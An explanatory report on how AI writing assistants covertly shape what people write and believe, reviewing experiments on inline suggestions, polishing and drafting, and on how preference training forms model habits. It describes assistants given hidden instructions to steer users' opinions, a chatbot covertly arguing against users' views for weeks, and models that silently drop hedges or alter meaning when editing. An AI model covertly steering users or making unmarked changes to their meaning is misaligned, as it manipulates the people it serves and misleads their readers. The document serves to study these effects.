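# How AI Writing Assistants Influence What People Write Without Their Noticing

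## What does it mean for a writing assistant to influence a text without disclosure?

A writing assistant is software, built on a language model, that suggests, edits or drafts text for a person who will present the result as their own. Examples include ChatGPT, when someone asks it to improve a cover letter, and the email feature that finishes a sentence in grey type. The assistant influences a text whenever the finished version differs from what the person would have written alone, and much of that difference is why people use the software. It becomes a problem when the difference goes beyond what the writer asked for and nobody mentions it. The writer may not notice that a claim has become firmer, and readers may not know that software was involved. Medicine had a similar problem before language models existed, when companies shaped papers that academics signed.

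### Three ways of getting help

Take an invented example. A shopkeeper wants to write to her local paper about closing a street to cars. Left alone, she writes:

> I think the town should close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays. My shop lost some trade when they tried it in spring, but the kids had somewhere to play. I'd give it one summer and then look at the takings.

Inline suggestions appear at the cursor as a person types, and pressing a key accepts them. Suppose a shop owner pauses after her first sentence, about to mention lost trade at her shop, and the assistant suggests in grey text, "This would create a safer and more vibrant community." She doesn't disagree, so she accepts it, and her next sentence now has to follow from safety and community. She may mention the lost trade later or not at all. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of 1,291 such writing sessions and 19 interviews,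 reports that people often judge a suggestion before they have worked out their own point, then elaborate on it.

Polishing means asking a model to improve or correct a text that already exists. She pastes in her three sentences and gets back:

> The town should close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays. Although the spring trial had a modest impact on local businesses, it gave families a vibrant place to gather. A summer-long pilot would allow the town to assess the economic effects.

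This reads well, but it leaves out "I think", turns her own loss into a modest impact on unnamed businesses, and replaces her plan to look at the takings, which left her free to change her mind, with an assessment by the town.

The model has to supply the most content when it drafts from notes. A writer types "Mill St, no cars Saturdays, yes for one summer, shop lost trade in spring, kids played", and the model returns four paragraphs, including a sentence about studies that link car-free streets to higher retail sales, though she had no such studies in mind.

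Writers mix different kinds of AI help. Many of the students in *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of essays written with ChatGPT, wrote their own draft first, then asked for a rewrite and pasted it over the original. In a story-writing task in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 38% of requests to the AI were for editing, 30% were for full drafts, and only 3% were for spelling or grammar.

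### How many people use AI to write

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing is among its three leading uses. The more detailed breakdowns are older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations up to July 2025 and found that writing was the most common work-related use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's global figures for writing as 28.1% of all messages and 39.6% of work messages. About two-thirds of work-related writing messages ask for changes to existing text, according to the Harvard D3 institute's summary of the 2025 study.

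People seem to use AI similarly at work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026 and found that almost a quarter of all use was editing text. The sample excludes the help people get directly in Word or Outlook. In all these studies, a language model sorted the messages into categories, so how borderline cases are counted depends on its labels.

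Surveys, which count people instead of messages, show more modest use. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult US citizens, 54% said they never use AI tools to help them write and 23% said they do so at least monthly. Among those who do, 45% had used AI to reword particular phrases, 32% to revise whole documents, and 14% to write whole documents or messages that they sent without editing. None of these sources counts inline suggestions separately, which is a gap because a person can accept dozens in a day without thinking of it as using AI.

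### Where a model's habits come from

A language model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on a figure of speech that models overuse, points out that the model cannot take back a token once it has produced it.

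All three kinds of help use the same procedure. When the shopkeeper asks for polishing, the text so far is her paragraph plus her request, and the model typically continues it by writing a complete new version rather than marking changes on the original. Her "I think" stays only if repeating it is a likely continuation at that point.

The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust them through preference training, which teaches the model to produce answers that human raters, or models of those raters, score highly. In the common version, raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula:

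P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Further training then pushes the language model toward high scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the result it aims at as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Because the score sits in an exponent, a faint lean among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

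Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured one such lean. They had two versions of Meta's Llama model, from before and after preference training, continue thousands of medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words between the two versions. They then showed people pairs of abstracts, similar in length and content, in which one contained many more of the words that the later version used more often. People chose that abstract 52.4% of the time, barely above chance. By the first formula, that corresponds to a gap in scores of about 0.1, which raises the odds of the favoured text by a tenth when β is 1 and 2.6-fold when β is 10. The experiment shows that raters have the lean, but it does not prove that the lean produced Llama's vocabulary, because the two versions differ in other training as well.

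OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a training reward. The company designed the reward to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but it unintentionally favored mentions of these creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, but during training the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses where the personality was switched off. Users noticed because goblins are more conspicuous than a subtle change such as a slightly milder verb.

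Leanings in values can arise the same way. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, one model scored versions of "Love" highest and the other scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The difference came from pretraining. Elle compared the scores of seven open reward models with answers to US opinion surveys and found that the ranking of groups whose opinions they matched best was broadly consistent, with less-educated people from the American South near the top. Those models are now old, and I would not expect that ranking to hold for today's assistants.

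A company can also steer writers deliberately by instructing its assistant to favour one side of a question, as experimenters have done. The writer sees the same kind of fluent sentence whether or not the influence is intended.

### Position, style and content

A writing assistant can influence a text's position by changing what it argues for or how firmly it argues. Researchers call a text's position for or against a proposition its stance, and often score it on a scale. An assistant can also influence style by changing vocabulary, tone and sentence structure, or content by adding or removing facts, reasons, examples or caveats.

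In the shopkeeper's case, the assistant added content when it inserted the studies on retail sales and changed the style when it inserted "vibrant." It also removed "I think," which is harder to classify. An editor would call that a change of style, but a reader may well take the new sentence as a firmer position. Such changes are easy to overlook because a hedge can look like padding even when the writer meant it.

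Three further terms describe what an assistant can change. A meaning shift is a difference in claims, emphasis or conclusion between a writer's text and the model's version of it. An attitude shift is a change in the opinion the writer reports, which can happen even if they discard the text. Homogenization means that texts by different writers become more alike, which can happen even when each writer is happy with the result.

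### Two failures of disclosure

The shopkeeper's assistant returned a clean paragraph without showing her what it had changed, a failure this report calls unmarked changes. Displaying insertions and deletions only partly helps. The display would show her that "I think" was gone, but not that her view now sounded more certain. This doesn't work for inline suggestions, because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

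The other failure is undeclared help, where the writer does not tell the reader that she used an assistant. She may be hiding it, or she may not have realized that a newspaper would care.

A writing assistant can change a text without showing the writer what it changed, and a writer can use an assistant without telling readers, but either can happen without the other. A student who has checked every edit may still hide the tool from a teacher, and a careful author may declare the tool but miss that it changed a conclusion. Unmarked changes make any declaration less informative, because writers can't report changes they haven't noticed. A shopkeeper who doesn't realize that an assistant changed her meaning can truthfully write "I used AI to improve the wording" and still mislead her readers.

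### How researchers measure influence

Measuring influence requires a comparison with the text the person would have produced alone. A randomized experiment provides this by choosing at random who gets the assistant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a model. Those 55 decided for themselves how much to use it, and about half wrote little or nothing with it. So when the researchers compare heavy users with the control group, they are partly comparing different kinds of people.

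Comparing a draft with its revision holds the writer fixed. For the same paper, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, which the students had revised after expert feedback. They then gave three models the same drafts and feedback. This separates the model's edits from the writer's quite cleanly. But the students had no chance to reject the models' edits, so the comparison measures what a model returns and may overstate how much of it people would keep in the text they send.

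Researchers can score texts by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, which another model computes so that similar texts lie close together. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted each essay before and after revision and drew an arrow between the two points. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and roughly parallel. Researchers can't tell from the distance what changed, however. Replacing every adjective can move a text a long way, while changing "lost some trade" to "gained some trade" may hardly move it, even though the meaning is reversed.

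A stance classifier measures position directly by sorting texts into for, against and neutral, or by placing them on a scale. Abdulhai and colleagues used gpt-4o to sort the money essays this way. Broad categories miss smaller changes in position. For example, one student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Asked to correct only the grammar, the model dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could reap the cars' advantages. A three-way classifier could file both versions under "against".

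With a model as judge, researchers can apply the method to almost any question they can put in words. The same team had gpt-4o label the types of argument in each essay, such as personal experience or statistics. This is cheap and fast, but the judge has been through preference training too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used answers that isolated known biases to test models that stand in for human preferences, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models can favour familiar phrasing over quality, which is a problem when they judge machine-edited prose.

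Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 UK adults write political paragraphs and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. About 10,000 readers, who did not know which was which, rated both kinds on 29 dimensions, from the writer's confidence to their likely income. These ratings measure how a text affects its readers, but they cannot establish which paragraph represents the writer more accurately. In 52.1% of the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own attempt.

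### What would show that a writer did not notice

Leaving a text unedited is weak evidence of whether a writer noticed the AI's influence. Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. The rest of the time, they may have missed the changes, approved of them or wanted to finish. Feeling in control is also weak evidence. Participants in *Reactive Writers* felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but they may never have seen a reason to.

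To test whether writers accept AI text merely because they don't know it can distort what they mean, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends, for example, to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on editing or on which version people preferred, which counts against that explanation. The result is weaker evidence about whether writers notice distortions, since a person can know that assistants exaggerate and still miss the exaggeration in the paragraph in front of them.

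A stronger test would start with a specific change, which the researcher identifies by comparing the final version with the writer's own draft. The writer would read the final version and, before anyone points out the change, mark where its claims differ from what they meant. Some passages should be unaltered, to catch guessing. The researcher would then reveal the change and ask whether the writer wants to keep it. A writer who missed the change has more reason to complain if they reject it than if they are content to keep it.

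With inline suggestions, the writer never produces a separate draft that researchers could compare with the final text. Researchers can still test whether a group with the assistant argued differently, on average, from a group without it, and ask the first group whether the assistant affected them. If the groups argued differently because of the assistant and nearly everyone in the first group says it did not affect them, many of them must be wrong, though researchers cannot tell which ones.

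## Do suggestions that appear while people type change what they argue and believe?

Several research teams have run this kind of group comparison, usually with an assistant they had set up to favour one side. The suggestions generally changed what people wrote. In the larger experiments they also shifted the writers' attitudes, and most writers do not seem to have noticed the shift. Predictive text is a familiar feature, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) cites a survey in which 44% of Americans said they use it at least somewhat often.

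### Early evidence from restaurant reviews

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos studied a phone keyboard that suggested phrases as well as single words. They trained its language model on Yelp restaurant reviews, with equal numbers from each star rating. Even so, raters judged the phrases it suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewer's own words in 164 of 263 comparisons. Single-word suggestions were not clearly biased in either direction.

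The team then asked 38 people to write four reviews each, two with keyboard suggestions that leaned positive and two with suggestions that leaned negative. Reviews written with the positive suggestions contained more praise, scoring 1.22 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.98 for those written with the negative ones. That gap was about three-quarters of the gap associated with rating a restaurant one star higher.

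The amount of criticism did not differ significantly, and neither did the change in star ratings from before to after writing. This is the closest to a null result on attitudes, but it is weak evidence because an experiment with 38 people could easily miss a small shift, and even the "negative" keyboard's phrases were slightly positive on average.

### An assistant that takes a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested much longer suggestions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had an assistant that favoured social media, and a third had one that criticised it. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the software showed a continuation from GPT-3 in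 grey, letter by letter, until it had suggested at least two sentences. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or keep typing.

The researchers placed a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad). But when a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions supported the writer's view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side, compared with 62% when GPT-3 was finishing a sentence the writer had begun. Ordinary assistants aren't given such instructions, and their suggestions may match the writer's view more often.

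A separate group of 500 people judged the essays sentence by sentence. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures are probably odds ratios, because they come from a logistic regression. If so, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%.

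Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and haste does explain part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the essays by 0.29 on average. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, but the assistant still affected what they argued even though they had plenty of time to write five sentences. Most people also didn't leave the writing to the assistant. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from suggestions.

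In a later survey, 35% of people who had written alone said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Jakesch and colleagues measured an attitude shift of 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and researchers usually call a shift of 0.2 small. The essays had shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, so the assistant seems to have affected what people argued more than what they believed.

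The researchers asked participants only after the task what they had believed beforehand, because stating a view earlier might have committed people to it. Even these recollections leaned toward the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have changed their minds and then misremembered their original views.

### How many people noticed

Jakesch and colleagues asked everyone who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of the people whose views it supported said they were not, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed. More than half of the people whose views it opposed still agreed that the suggestions were balanced. The researchers also asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed people's thinking and argument. About 34% of those it agreed with said yes, compared with about 20% of those it disagreed with.

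The people who admitted to being influenced probably do not account for the whole effect. They made up between a fifth and a third of the assisted writers, so each would have had to move by roughly a full point on a scale that spans two points to produce the average difference of 0.29. Many of the people who reported no influence were probably influenced too.

The question about balance is harder to interpret because no group used an even-handed assistant, so it is unclear how many people would call any fluent assistant balanced. Participants also thought highly of the assistant. Among those whose views it supported, 84% called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those whose views it opposed said it was not knowledgeable.

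### Five more issues, with a list of arguments for comparison

Jakesch and three co-authors of the earlier study joined Sterling Williams-Ceci on a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Participants in the earlier study might simply have learned new arguments, and nobody had recorded their opinions in advance. The follow-up's two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, address both weaknesses.

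In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. The third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

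People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes) with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average difference of half a point could mean, for example, that half the writers moved from "not sure" to a mild yes and the other half did not move.

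The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so learning new arguments probably does not explain the whole shift. However, the comparison does not isolate the act of writing. Some of the difference may come from attention and timing, because people can skim a list once and forget it, while suggestions keep appearing and continue the sentence the writer has just begun.

Roughly 30% of the participants accepted no suggested words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. They chose to refuse the suggestions, so they are not a random sample. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same happened here, the refusers included a larger share of opponents of testing than the control group did, which makes a shift toward testing among them more surprising. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including"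 these participants, which could mean only that the average shift held with them in the sample.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", it suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions toward its position, while those who wrote alone did not. The shift on subjects like the death penalty considerably extends the finding of Jakesch and colleagues, who had chosen social media as their topic partly because few people hold entrenched views on it.

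Most participants again did not notice the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### Warnings did not help

Telling participants about the bias did not reduce the attitude shift, although the researchers had expected that people who knew about it would resist it. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task and debriefed others straight afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the study's senior researcher, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

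What we can conclude from this depends on how the warning was worded. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. People may ignore a general notice but still benefit from one that names the side an assistant favours. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the biased suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it.

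Warnings can work against chatbots that argue openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested general and specific warnings before people talked with a model trying to change their beliefs. People can discount an argument because it comes from a chatbot, but this is harder when a suggestion completes their own sentence. That may be why the results differ, though the wording of the warnings could also explain it.

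In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people wrote short essays with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They relied on the suggestions less when the researchers presented the AI as having values. But relying less on an assistant may not protect people much if even those who accept no suggestions change their minds.

### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own point

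*Reactive Writers* examines what happens between a suggestion appearing and the writer finishing the essay. Its researchers had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then immediately played the session back to them, pausing at each suggestion to ask what they had been thinking. The paper draws on these interviews to describe a three-step process.

The first is attention capture, in which a writer pauses to think, a suggested sentence appears at the cursor, and the writer starts reading it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. That participant started typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Several participants said that judging a suggested sentence took less effort than composing their own.

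In the second step, which the researchers call agreement-governed inclusion, writers keep a suggestion if they agree with it. Many accepted a suggestion as long as it did not contradict them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". A writer who does this can end up arguing the opposite of what they had planned without ever accepting a false statement. Good prose made writers even less selective. One participant took the vocabulary as a sign of expertise and, after about four sentences, began pressing tab to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

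In the third step, post-hoc personalization, writers adapt the suggestion to their own voice and experience. Their edits tended to leave the main idea unchanged. One writer accepted a generic sentence about connecting people around the world, then felt a need to explain why they had said it and added a personal story. The same writer also removed "overall" from the claim that social media is, overall, good for society, because they doubted that the benefits outweighed the harms. That left the claim that social media is good for society, which a reader could easily take as stronger than the original.

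Suggestions sometimes influenced even the people who rejected them. Two participants disliked the suggestions they saw and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still determined their subject. Others resisted more successfully, including the fast typist, a trained writer who found that the suggestions almost never matched what they wanted to say.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues recorded in 2023, using a language model to sort the essays and suggestions into 20 topics, such as addiction or keeping in touch with family. On average, assisted writers took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. This fits the idea that reading and judging suggestions takes time writers would otherwise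 spend thinking.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds that the essay covered it 3.97 times as high. When the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If 20% of writers would have covered a topic anyway, these increases would raise that share to about 50% and about 29%, respectively.

Those two figures are correlations, and they probably overstate the effect. The model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed, so someone who is writing about loneliness will get more suggestions about loneliness. The odds ratios do not separate this from the effect of the suggestions on the writer. The comparison between the two assistants is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the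 positive one wrote more about global connections and staying close to friends and family. This shows that the assistants changed what people wrote about. But the data come from the 2023 experiment, so this is a more detailed analysis of the same result, not a replication.

*Reactive Writers* also proposes that assistants show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put ideas that might change the topic or stance in a sidebar, preferably with alternatives. The study did not test these designs. Naaman takes a simpler precaution by turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

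### Why writing something might make people believe it

People do not always believe what they write, so the shift in attitudes needs its own explanation. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that the assistant had simply persuaded people with good arguments, partly because essays leaned toward its side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion should build up gradually. This is not strong evidence, because the software pushed each new sentence in the same direction, so the essays would have leaned from the start whether or not the writers were being persuaded. The weaker effect of the fixed list in the later study is better evidence that arguments alone do not explain the shift.

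Williams-Ceci named three other candidates to Dolan, all from older research on how behaviour affects attitudes.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having said one thing while believing another. A writer who doubted standardized tests but has just argued for them can relieve that discomfort by deciding the tests are not so bad. If dissonance causes the shift in belief, the shift should be largest among people who wrote against their own view, and smaller when they had an excuse, such as being told to argue that side.

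Self-perception theory, which does not rely on discomfort, holds that people often work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. Someone with no settled view on fracking rereads their essay, sees that it opposes fracking and concludes that they do too. The effect should be strongest for people with weak opinions. It should weaken if the screen highlights every phrase the software suggested, since the essay is then poorer evidence of what the writer thinks.

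According to the biased scanning explanation, people who have spent ten minutes writing with suggestions in favour of testing answer the survey more favourably because the arguments for it are fresher in their minds than the arguments against. If so, asking them to list arguments against testing before the survey should undo much of the shift, and so should waiting a few days.

The existing results fit biased scanning slightly better. It explains why people who accepted no suggestions might still shift their views, since they had read the suggestions. It also explains why a debriefing would fail, since learning that the software was biased does not remove its arguments from memory. If people were instead inferring their views from their essays, a debriefing should help, because it gives them an excuse for what they wrote and a reason to trust the essay less as a guide to their views.

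Neither point is decisive. People who refuse suggestions may still write a more one-sided essay in their own words (the 1.65 figure is weak evidence that they do) and then draw conclusions from it. A debriefing gives no excuse to someone who is sure the assistant had no effect on them. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. An experiment that could do so would randomly assign people to list opposing arguments, to see the software's words highlighted, or to do neither, and would measure their attitudes immediately and some weeks later.

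### Limits of the experiments

The assistants in the 2023 and 2026 studies were deliberately one-sided. Commercial assistants also have leanings, but usually weaker ones, and the 2023 team needed two hidden instructions to stop GPT-3 from following the writer's view. The experiments therefore show what a company could do if it wanted to steer its users, and probably overstate what an ordinary assistant does in one session. But people use real assistants every day, and neither study measured the effect of repeated use.

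The models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also far behind current systems, and it is not obvious whether newer ones would influence writers more or less. A newer model might write more convincing suggestions, or it might better predict what the writer already meant to say.

Participants in the 2023 study earned $1.50 for about six minutes of work on a post that nobody would answer. People writing to their own neighbours might check the suggestions more carefully, and the smaller effect among slower writers suggests that care weakens the effect somewhat. Both studies measured attitudes in the same sitting, so neither shows whether the shift lasts until the next day.

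There has been little independent replication. Four researchers worked on both studies, and three of them, Bhat, Jakesch and Naaman, also worked on *Reactive Writers*. Baumler and Daumé cite work by a different team, Dhillon and colleagues, which also found that suggestions can influence the opinions people express, especially when the suggestions are a paragraph long.

Baumler and Daumé found that suggestions had limited influence when they went against gender stereotypes. They asked 414 people to write short stories, some of them with a keyboard that offered up to three next words, as phones do. For each story, the keyboard either always followed gender stereotypes or always went against them, for instance by suggesting "she" for a president. Suggestions against the stereotype led to more stories that broke it in some scenarios. But writers overrode these suggestions much more often than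 stereotypical ones, and stories that broke the stereotype were not the majority in any scenario. One-word suggestions may be too short to overcome what people already expect, especially when they have a character in mind.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The best evidence on covert influence in everyday use comes from chatbots, and it is much less alarming. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 registered voters from three US states used a custom-built chatbot for their ordinary questions. After four weeks of getting used to it, some of them received a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation gave a natural opening.

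Using a covertly modified chatbot for eight weeks moved participants' attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.49 points. In a vote on a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, the covert version would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and seven weekly surveys during that time found no detectable effect either.

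The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to encourage it. When the subject did come up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Low exposure does not fully explain the small effect, though. After adjusting for people who never received the message, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only about 0.09 points among those who did. A passing remark in a chat about something else does not seem to persuade people much.

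| Experiment | How people met the argument | Attitude shift |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Inline suggestions, one essay | About 0.2 standard deviations |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Inline suggestions, one essay | Almost 0.5 points out of five |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Occasional remarks over eight weeks of chat | 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points |
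| Velez and colleagues, open | One persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points |

The inline suggestions in the 2026 writing study shifted people's views about as much as an openly persuasive conversation did, though the comparison is rough because the topics, participants and questions differed. Two differences could explain why inline suggestions have more effect than a covert chatbot. The chatbot can push a view only when the subject comes up, whereas someone writing about the death penalty has already chosen the subject, and the assistant can return to it at every pause. A chatbot's remark also stays in its reply, where the user can agree with it, ignore it or forget it, while an accepted suggestion becomes part of an argument that the writer goes on to support and present as their own.

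A side experiment in the same project supports the point about choosing the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced view and others a favourable one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, close to what Jakesch and colleagues found with inline suggestions on the same topic. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. Having certain arguments fresh in mind can't easily explain a difference that lasts that long. This suggests that shifts from inline suggestions could last too, though nobody has shown that they do.

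Participants also noticed the covert chatbot's persuasion to some extent. They rated it 0.13 points higher on trying to persuade them than users of the unmodified version rated theirs, and they were less inclined to keep using it. A company that steered an inline assistant might also lose users, but the writing experiments could not test this because their control groups had no assistant to rate.

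Inline suggestions could also have limited influence because most of what people type is not about contested issues. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share is similar for emails and posts, an opinionated assistant would rarely have a chance to influence people's views. But it would have that chance in the conversations and documents where people do set out their views.

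## Does asking a model to polish a text change its meaning?

Polishing looks safer than inline suggestions because the writer has already decided what to say and can check the result against a draft. But the risk depends heavily on the request. When people ask for an improvement or a rewrite, models often change how firmly a text argues and sometimes which side it takes. They change much less when asked only to fix grammar, spelling and punctuation. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software that scores texts. The evidence is fairly strong that edits lean in certain directions, but weak on how often a writer's claim gets lost.

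### More neutral essays among heavy users

Abdulhai and colleagues had 55 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let them use gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as they liked. The researchers classed people as light users if the model had generated less than 40% of their essay, based on the participant's own estimate and a check against the chat transcript. There were 27 heavy users and 28 light users, including 12 who refused to let the model write any of the essay.

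The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among the 45 people without a model. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the people without a model had written neutral essays, the share among heavy users would be about 51%. In a group of 27, that is a difference of five or six essays.

The paper gives two p values for this comparison, 0.017 in a figure caption and "p < 0.036" in the text. A p value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the groups were alike. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy matters less than the fact that heavy users chose to rely on the model. People with no firm view about money may be more inclined to let the model write the essay, and they might have written something neutral without it. The questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to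 AI but not money, so the essays can't be compared with earlier opinions. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 people would have kept the benefit of randomization, although including the light users would have made any effect look smaller.

The transcripts do show the model hedging. When one light user asked how money leads to happiness, gpt-4o-mini began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". Another pasted in a draft saying that money "is not needed for happiness". The model suggested "is not strictly necessary" instead, and the participant kept the new wording.

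Heavy users did sense a problem with their essays. They rated them as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the control group rated theirs, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied.

### The same drafts, revised by students and by models

The team's editing study avoids self-selection because students and models revised the same drafts. The models (gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) received the expert's feedback and one of five instructions.

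To measure how much the vocabulary changed, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two texts:

JSD = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p and q are a word's share of the first and second text, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all words. The result is zero when both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and it rises as their word frequencies diverge.

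The students' own revisions centred on 0.2 to 0.3. With a general instruction to revise, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.476, and it changed the text least of the three models. Many of gpt-5-mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models removed much of the first person, along with arguments from personal experience.

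The paper reports that large changes persisted even under "minimal" and "grammar" instructions, but the exact prompts weaken that claim. The "minimal" instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a full rewrite. The 31–56% drop in pronouns and the average divergence of about 0.6 are therefore not surprising.

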